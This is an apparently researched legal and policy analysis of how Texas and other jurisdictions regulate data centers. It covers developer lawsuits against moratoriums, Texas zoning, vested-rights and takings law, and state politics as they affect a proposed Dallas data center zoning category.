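In DeKalb County, Georgia, a company sued for $30 million, claiming that county leaders had promised it could build a data center on land it owned, but that the county misled it for several years and then imposed a moratorium. WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026) reported the suit on August 10, the day before the Dallas memo. A day later, WSB-TV's *Another company says DeKalb leaders promised they could build a data center* (2026) reported a similar complaint from a second company, but it isn't clear whether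 that company sued.

The Michigan case is closer to Dallas's position because the defendant is a city. On August 20, Petrus (2026) reported in *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project* that Raeden Acquisitions and Cal Realty had sued Gibraltar in federal court, claiming that its moratorium had unlawfully stopped a data center application. The 100 MW project would occupy the former McLouth Steel site, according to *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium* (Allnutt, 2026). The moratorium lasts a year, according to CBS News' *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium*.

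Arauz Peña reported that another Michigan town, whose leaders had voted to limit data center construction, had already settled and allowed a project after the developer put legal pressure on them.

In Hawkins, Tennessee, a cryptocurrency mining company sued over what it called an outright ban on data centers, claiming the ban violated its rights to due process and equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware. No other suit against an alleged outright ban was found.

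Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee has since dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium without prejudice, so the developer can correct the problems and file again. This may be the Hawkins case, but the article's summary does not identify the county or city.

No rulings in the DeKalb or Gibraltar cases have turned up, and both may still be pending.

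### Four types of claim

The lawsuits make four main types of claim. They differ in how much they depend on the limited powers of Texas counties.

| Type of claim | Cases that raise it | Does it depend on the defendant being a Texas county? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of authority | Hill County; Hood County (Fort Spunky) | Largely |
| Taking of property | Hill County | No |
| Unlawful procedure or unequal treatment | Hill County; Hood County (Projects Red and Yellow); Hawkins | Mostly not |
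| Rights from earlier filings, contracts or promises | Hill County; DeKalb County; Gibraltar | No |

RCM Hill used all four. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, called the complaint "multipronged". Pleading several claims helps a developer because only one needs to succeed.

### Lack of authority

A Texas county has only the powers that the state constitution or a statute gives it, expressly or by necessary implication. RCM Hill cited a century of Texas Supreme Court decisions for this rule, under which courts resolve any reasonable doubt about a power against the county. It also cited a 2023 attorney general's opinion that Franklin County could not adopt a moratorium on solar power. The opinion did not bind the court, but the facts were very similar, and Hill County's own attorney had reached the same conclusion about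 data centers.

This was probably the company's strongest claim, but it would not apply to Dallas. Texas gives larger cities "home rule", which lets them regulate for the general welfare unless state or federal law forbids it. RCM Hill drew this contrast in a footnote. Dallas is a home-rule city with zoning power, so a developer would need to find a law that prohibits the city's rule. Bettencourt is taking this approach with San Marcos.

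Hood County falls between the two. Its watershed law gives it some planning power, so the Fort Spunky dispute is about how far that power extends.

### Taking of property

The US Constitution requires a government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. RCM Hill argued first that the moratorium was a taking because it had removed all economically viable use of the site, which would entitle the company to compensation more or less automatically. If the court disagreed, RCM Hill asked it to weigh the economic harm, the company's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the county's action.

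The first argument looks weak on the company's own figures. The county's appraisal district valued most of the land at $7,100 an acre for its existing use, or about $5.7 million for 800 acres, which is a small fraction of the contract price but more than zero. The company answered that its property was the right to buy the land, and that this right was worth less than nothing because it meant paying $100,000 an acre for farmland worth $7,100 an acre.

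The outcome would then have depended on whether contracts to buy land, and eligibility for a place in a grid study, count as property. Law360 reported a similar problem in Tennessee, where the judge found the developer inconsistent about the type of property interest it claimed. A company that already owns its site, as the DeKalb plaintiff says it does, has a simpler case.

The second argument fit the facts better because the company had spent money when the county had no land use rules. But the moratorium was due to end after a year, and a delay usually costs an owner less than a permanent ban.

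Cities can face takings claims as easily as counties can. The usual remedy is money, so a city may have to compensate an owner even for a rule it had the authority to adopt.

### Unlawful procedure and unequal treatment

Developers in several federal suits say moratoriums expressly target them and violate due process, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. Due process requires a government to follow fair procedures and not act arbitrarily.

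RCM Hill objected to the waiver process in particular. The moratorium set no deadline for deciding on a waiver, did not list what an applicant had to submit, and did not identify which state and federal laws an applicant had to show it obeyed. A government could avoid these drafting defects by publishing clear standards and deadlines.

The company's complaint that the county had singled out data centers was less convincing, because the agenda item for the moratorium also covered large energy storage and power generation projects. The county exempted other industries, but zoning codes routinely treat different uses differently.

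The developers in the Project Red and Project Yellow suit made a narrower procedural claim, that the county had missed a legal deadline. A missed deadline is easier to prove than arbitrary conduct if the deadline applies, but the judge decided that it didn't.

### Earlier filings, contracts and promises

The Texas Constitution prohibits retroactive laws and laws that impair contracts. RCM Hill relied on both prohibitions because it had signed its four land contracts between April 2025 and January 2026, before the county proposed a moratorium. Brassell's letter helped the company show that it had checked the county's existing rules before committing itself. However, the quoted part of the letter only described those rules and did not promise to keep them.

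The DeKalb plaintiff says it received an actual promise. If it has the promise in writing from someone with authority to bind the county, its position is stronger than RCM Hill's was. An informal assurance from one official would be much weaker evidence.

In Gibraltar, the moratorium stopped an application the developers already had under way. Fort Worth's proposed moratorium would avoid that dispute for many projects by exempting zoning applications already submitted.

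## Where a Dallas zoning rule would stand in court

Dallas can almost certainly regulate where data centers go, because state law expressly gives cities that power. The new rules would be easier to challenge if the city applied them to projects already under way, forced an existing data center to close, or set standards that no available site could meet. We found no ruling on a Texas city's data center zoning, so these conclusions rest mainly on the statutes.

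### The case for regulating instead of banning

On August 11, 2026, the day of the Dallas memo, the Bedford city council discussed its own draft rules for data centers. According to KERA News, Mayor Dan Cogan said that an outright ban "sets you up for litigation in the future" and that "instead, you regulate them."

Cogan's advice makes legal sense. An owner who can still build under strict rules will struggle to prove that the city took all the land's value. A city can also defend a setback or a noise limit by pointing to the harm it prevents. To defend a citywide ban, it has to argue that no site is suitable and no condition would help.

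A regulation can come very close to a ban in practice. Bedford's draft would confine data centers to industrial areas, which cover only about four acres. City Manager Andrea Roy said a data center might need 100 acres. The draft would therefore allow data centers but exclude nearly all large ones.

The developers' lawsuits so far are a poor test of Cogan's claim. Most concern moratoriums or decisions by counties with little zoning power, and no developer appears to have sued San Marcos over its ban.

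### City zoning power

The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 211. Municipal Zoning Authority*, part of the state's Local Government Code, allows a city to regulate the size of buildings, the share of a lot they cover, the open space around them, and the location and use of buildings and land. That authority covers most of what Dallas staff propose, including the size classes and the buffers, and would also cover an SUP requirement if the council added one.

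The list of zoning powers in Chapter 211 of the Texas Local Government Code does not mention noise studies or cooling systems. Dallas could defend its standards for both as conditions on how an owner uses a building. As a home-rule city, it can also rely on its general power to protect public welfare. The chapter's goals for zoning include health and an adequate water supply, which helps the city's case.

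Chapter 211 requires every city to allow licensed pawnshops in at least one zoning classification and forbids cities to require a specific use permit (SUP) for them. The chapter has no such protection for data centers. A court could infer that the Legislature left cities free to require SUPs for data centers, and perhaps to exclude them.

Chapter 211 also requires Dallas's zoning rules to follow a comprehensive plan. It requires the council to hold a public hearing, publish notice more than two weeks ahead, and wait for the plan commission's final report before it votes. A developer could ask a court to throw out rules the council adopted without these steps.

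If a zoning change would make a lawful existing use "nonconforming" (no longer permitted under the new rules), the city must notify the property's owners and occupants at least 10 days before each hearing. It must also notify anyone listed on the tax roll as an owner of business equipment there. In a colocation center, that could include customers who own the servers.

If the owners of at least 20 percent of the affected land protest a zoning change in writing, it needs votes from three-fourths of the council, which is 12 of 15 members in Dallas. Opponents would have trouble reaching 20 percent for a citywide amendment, because the city counts all the land the change covers.

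### Limits on moratoriums

The Texas Legislature regulates moratoriums separately, in Chapter 212 of the same code. Dallas could adopt one only after two public hearings at least 30 days apart and two readings of the ordinance at least 28 days apart. The city must also give 30 days' notice of the first hearing. The process takes at least 88 days and produces a 90-day moratorium. Final adoption needs 12 council votes.

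The city would also have to justify the pause in writing. One permitted reason is a shortage of "essential public facilities", which the law defines as water, sewer, storm drainage and streets, but not electricity. For commercial land, a city can instead show that its existing rules do not protect public health, safety or welfare. Dallas could reasonably argue this because its code has no rules written for data centers.

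A city can extend a moratorium, but the total may not exceed 180 days. That probably would not give Dallas enough time to finish its amendment, since staff took more than 15 months just to draft new billboard rules.

These limits cover moratoriums that affect only residential or commercial property, and the definition of commercial property excludes land zoned for heavy industry. A moratorium confined to heavy industrial land would therefore seem to fall outside Chapter 212, although the city would still need to show that it had the power to adopt one.

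The Dallas proposal is a permanent zoning rule, so on an ordinary reading Chapter 212 does not limit it. State Senator Paul Bettencourt's view that a ban can be a "de facto" moratorium is arguable, because the subchapter does not define "moratorium". His argument would be much weaker against rules that still let developers build.

### Vested rights

Texas cities could once apply new land use rules to planned projects that had no permit yet, and sometimes to projects that had one, according to the Texas Real Estate Research Center. The Houston lawyer Reid Wilson explains in *Chapter 245* that under the older, judge-made law, a project became vested only when the city issued a permit.

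The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 245. Issuance of Local Permits* moved that date to the day of the developer's first application. When a project needs several permits, the rules in force on that day govern all of them. The application must give the city "fair notice of the project and the nature of the permit sought".

The definition of a permit includes a contract for water or wastewater service from a city-owned utility, so a developer may be able to lock in today's zoning rules without applying for a building permit.

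Chapter 245 still leaves Dallas some power over projects that have already filed. Its protection does not extend to:

- zoning regulations, unless they affect matters such as landscaping, "property classification", lot size, lot coverage or building size
- regulations for utility connections
- fees that the city charges with development permits
- regulations to prevent imminent injury or destruction of property, within limits

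Under this list, a buffer that reduces the buildable part of a lot probably could not apply to a project with vested rights. A noise study requirement might apply, because it does not change the building's size or the share of the lot it covers. The developer would argue that creating a new land use category changed the "property classification". The chapter does not define that phrase, and the outcome of the dispute could determine whether the noise and cooling standards apply to projects already filed.

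Dallas might have more success by making its cooling standard a condition of connecting to the city's water system. Fort Worth has already used its water utility to require closed-loop cooling.

A developer who wins under Chapter 245 can get a court order and may recover attorney's fees. The chapter does not provide for damages, so a city that wrongly applies new rules to an old project does not have to pay the developer for the delay under this law.

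### Existing data centers

Dallas can adopt rules that its existing data centers do not meet, but closing one of them could be very expensive. Under a 2023 addition to Chapter 211, a person may continue a nonconforming use unless the city requires that person to stop. If the city does so, the owner can choose between two remedies:

- payment for the costs of stopping and for the property's loss in market value
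- permission to keep operating until the business has earned back the same amount

Suppose a data center is worth $800 million in operation and $100 million once the city orders it to stop, and closing it costs another $20 million. The city would have to pay the owner $720 million or let the data center keep running until the owner had recovered that sum. If the owner appealed to a court, the city would need clear and convincing evidence that its figure was correct.

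This law protects people who are already using a property. A company that has only bought land or announced a project has no existing use for the city to stop, so it would have to rely on vested rights or the constitution. An owner who intentionally abandons the use for six months loses the protection.

### Taking of property

The Texas Constitution requires adequate compensation when a government takes, damages or destroys property for public use. The word "damages" makes this protection broader than the federal one, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Kerrville’s new rules effectively block data centers, battery storage*. The federal rule on lost economic use that RCM Hill invoked comes from a 1992 US Supreme Court case, *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*.

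Dallas has already lost a similar case. The Kerr County Lead reports that in *City of Dallas v. Trinity East Energy*, a Texas appeals court ruled in 2022 that the city had taken property by blocking gas drilling, because this made an existing drilling lease worthless.

A data center developer who owns land would usually have a weaker claim than Trinity East did. A drilling lease is worth little without drilling, but an owner in a commercial or mixed-use district can still build offices, shops or something else the zoning permits. A company whose lease allowed only a data center would be closer to Trinity East's position.

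Ordinary zoning often lowers the value of land, and cities do not have to pay owners for every loss. Dallas could therefore require buffers and quieter equipment even if doing so made a project less profitable. An owner's claim for compensation becomes more likely to succeed as the rules leave fewer profitable uses for the land.

### House Bill 2127 and the suit against Dallas

House Bill 2127 is the 2023 "Death Star" law that Bettencourt has cited against San Marcos. It bars local rules in any field that one of eight state codes occupies: Agriculture, Business and Commerce, Finance, Insurance, Labor, Natural Resources, Occupations, and Property.

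The list omits the Water Code, the Utilities Code and the Local Government Code, which gives cities their zoning power. A developer would therefore need to show that a Dallas standard intruded on a field covered by one of the eight listed codes, and none obviously covers noise, cooling or buffers. A cryptocurrency company might argue that the proposed exclusion of mining intrudes on the Finance Code's field, but a rule about where people may run computers does not clearly regulate finance.

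The law also requires local rules to be consistent with state law generally, so Bettencourt could make a second argument, that a ban conflicts with the state's limits on moratoriums.

Courts have given cities little guidance on these questions. San Marcos council members told Ma in July 2026 that nobody had yet tested the law in court, and no ruling applying it to a city's zoning has been found.

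A suit against Dallas could provide some guidance. On October 29, 2025, three residents asked a Denton County court to strike down more than 100 of the city's ordinances. *Plaintiffs' Original Petition* (Kyles, Rodriquez and Brown, 2025) relies heavily on a memo the city wrote while the Legislature was considering the bill. After an assistant city attorney testified against the bill, a legislator asked which ordinances it would affect, and Dallas replied with a list of 133.

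The residents argue that the law can affect an ordinance only by making it void, so Dallas's list was an admission that all 133 ordinances on it would be void if the bill passed. That argument looks weak, because a city's warning about a pending bill does not determine what the enacted law means. Some of the ordinances may still conflict with the law, and the residents say Dallas repealed a few after they complained.

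The petition's first ten claims all rely on the Insurance Code to challenge local insurance rules for businesses such as food trucks, ambulances and valet parking companies. These claims have little to do with data centers, but the residents are suing as taxpayers, on the theory that the city spends public money enforcing void rules. If the court accepts this theory, a Dallas resident with no stake in a data center might be able to challenge the new category too.

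The law also lets plaintiffs sue in any county where the city is located, and Dallas extends into Dallas, Collin, Denton, Kaufman and Rockwall counties. No ruling in the residents' case has been found.

### Challenges to the new category

A developer could argue that the standards, taken together, amount to a ban. Kerrville's ordinance illustrates the risk. It prohibits data centers within 500 feet of homes, parks, schools, churches and several other places, and it adds a 300-foot setback from major roads. The Kerr County Lead reported that council member Jeff Harris said these distances might eliminate every site in the city, and that the planning director agreed. Harris also said that the city did not want these projects but had to be "proactive" in how it said so.

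Those remarks would help a developer prove that Kerrville meant to exclude data centers. The Kerr County Lead compares the ordinance to the distance rules that Texas cities use for adult businesses, which courts have often upheld. But the Legislature expressly authorized such rules for adult businesses in a separate chapter of state law, and not for data centers. Dallas could protect itself by mapping the sites that remain under its draft and keeping the map in the public record.

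A single buffer would be harder to attack. Courts generally uphold a zoning distance if the city had a reasonable basis for it, even if another distance would also have been reasonable. Irving uses 300 feet from residential zoning, according to a law student's guide, Compute Law Blog's *Texas zoning and land use for AI data centers*. Fort Worth's study commission recommended 350 feet. Dallas does not have to match either, but it should be able to support its distance with noise measurements or engineering advice.

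The city's board of adjustment may also grant exceptions, called variances, when strict enforcement would cause unnecessary hardship. For an existing structure, the board may consider whether complying with a rule would reduce the lot's buildable area by at least 25 percent. A variance needs votes from 75 percent of the board's members, but the option would help Dallas answer a claim that its buffer is too rigid.

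The four types of site in the staff proposal also create a problem under Chapter 211, which requires zoning rules to be uniform "for each class or kind of building in a district". Suppose two developers plan identical data centers in the same district, one on a brownfield site and the other on undeveloped land. If only one has to do a noise study, the difference could support a lawsuit. Dallas would need to show that the type of site makes a real difference to noise or water use, which seems doubtful for two identical buildings.

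Adding an SUP requirement would increase the risk of uneven decisions. Trey Wilson, a San Antonio real estate lawyer, said a government cannot refuse a project just because it is controversial (Garcia, 2026, *Can local gov push pause on data centers?*). A council that approved one data center and rejected a similar one nearby would need to give reasons tied to the sites. Written standards reduce this risk because staff apply the same test to everyone, so the staff draft is probably safer in this respect than San Antonio's case-by-case votes.

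### An example from the Stemmons corridor

The campus that Crow Holdings plans in the Stemmons corridor could fall under both old and new rules. Suppose the council adopts the new category on August 11, 2027, a year after the memo, with immediate effect. Suppose also that the campus has three buildings, A, B and C, and that on January 15, 2027 the developer files a site plan showing A and B as data centers on the vacant lot. These dates and filings are hypothetical.

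| Building | Land | Building permit application | In the January plan? | Likely rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vacant lot | January 15, 2027 | Yes | Old |
| B | Vacant lot | October 1, 2027 | Yes | Old |
| C | Market Hall site | February 1, 2028 | No | New |

The old rules apply most clearly to Building A because the developer filed everything before the council adopted the new rules. They also apply to Building B, even though the developer applied for its permit seven weeks after adoption. The city knew about the building, its use and its location from the January plan, so the later application belongs to the same series of permits.

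Building C would probably fall under the new rules because the January plan did not cover its land. The developer could argue that all three buildings were always one project. That argument would be much stronger if an earlier filing had described a campus extending onto the Market Hall site. The City of Austin's *Vested Rights webpage* explains that vested rights belong to a project, not a property, so owning both sites would not be enough to exempt Building C.

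Several other facts could change the result:

- **Changes to the plan.** If the developer replaced Building B with something very different, the city could call it a new project. Chapter 245 has no exact test for how much change is too much.
- **An incomplete application.** The city may let an application expire after 45 days if it promptly told the developer what was missing and the developer did not supply it.
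- **A long delay.** The city may set an expiration date for a project that makes no progress, but no earlier than five years after the first application. For this campus, that would be January 15, 2032.

If Dallas measures whole campuses, staff might count the floor area of Buildings A and B when deciding which size class Building C belongs to. Chapter 245 would protect A and B from the new standards, but it doesn't clearly prevent the city from counting their floor area.

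The real campus may already have vested rights. The zoning confirmations requested in April and July 2026 probably do not count, because a permit under Chapter 245 is an authorization that a developer must obtain. The site's active building permit could count, but its effect depends on whether the application described a data center campus, a single building or only work on the existing hall. The first building is due in late 2027, so its main applications will almost certainly come before any new Dallas rules.

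### Governor Abbott's orders

The state can stop a data center that Dallas has approved, mainly by withholding a grid connection or an environmental permit. Governor Greg Abbott's August 2026 audit order barred regulators and ERCOT from approving any data center connections until the audit was done, according to Webb (2026) in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*.

The audit covered about 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, with 200 gigawatts of future demand, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). That demand is more than twice the highest the grid had ever met. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reported that on September 21, Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits until the audit was complete.

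Because Abbott's orders did not change the Dallas code, a developer could keep filing local applications during the pause and gain vested rights under the current rules. A state pause therefore delays construction but does not necessarily give the city more control over what developers build.

### Governor-elect Hinojosa's pledge

Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, pledged an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the Legislature passes new protections. She said before the election that it would apply to "any new permits" (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). She wants companies to prove that households will not pay more for electricity or water, and she would end state subsidies and the use of nondisclosure agreements.

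Hinojosa also wants Texans to help decide "if and how data centers come into their communities". That is close to what Chad West wants for Dallas, and it suggests she would oppose a bill to take zoning power away from cities. Her moratorium has no fixed end date, so its length would depend on legislators who may not agree with her.

### The 2027 Legislature

Texas lawmakers could strengthen the Dallas rules or override them in the session that begins in January 2027. Ardary (2026) reported in *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session* that they filed more than 1,200 bills on November 9 alone. Kayla Landeros, who teaches land law at Baylor University, told Ma that legislators would probably decide whether to give counties more authority or take away cities' power to ban data centers.

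Senate Bill 338, by Republican State Senator Charles Perry, would require new data centers to use closed-loop cooling, an equally efficient system or an alternative water source such as brackish water, according to the senator's announcement in The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities* (2026). The bill would also let the Public Utility Commission set statewide standards for noise, light and buffer zones. A data center that did not comply could lose its grid connection or local tax breaks.

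The bill has a good chance in the Senate, since Perry and his 15 joint authors make up a majority of its 31 members. All but one of the 16 are Republicans. The bill would still need to pass the House and avoid a veto by the new governor.

Senate Bill 338 could make much of the Dallas cooling standard redundant. Its effect on local buffers is less certain because the announcement does not say whether cities could set wider ones. Under Chapter 211, when a zoning regulation and another law set different standards, the higher standard controls, so Dallas could keep a wider buffer unless the final bill said otherwise.

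Support for local control crosses party lines. In June, Republican convention delegates pushed for more local power over data centers, potentially putting them at odds with Abbott (Schneider 2026, *Texas Republicans press for local control over spread of AI data centers*). Democrats won most of the state's leadership positions in November after promising to restrain the industry (Walden 2026, *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers*). In an August poll cited by Bickerton, 57 percent of registered voters said they would oppose a data center in their community and 30 percent said they would support one. A bill to cancel city zoning rules would be unpopular, but a narrower bill against outright bans might pass.

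### Federal action

Congress could override local data center rules, but no federal law or order doing so was found. Abbott and President Donald Trump disagreed about data centers in August, according to the headline of an article by Dearmore (2026) in *What to know about data center development in Dallas*. For now, federal law affects the Dallas proposal mainly through constitutional claims that developers can bring over property rights and fair procedure.
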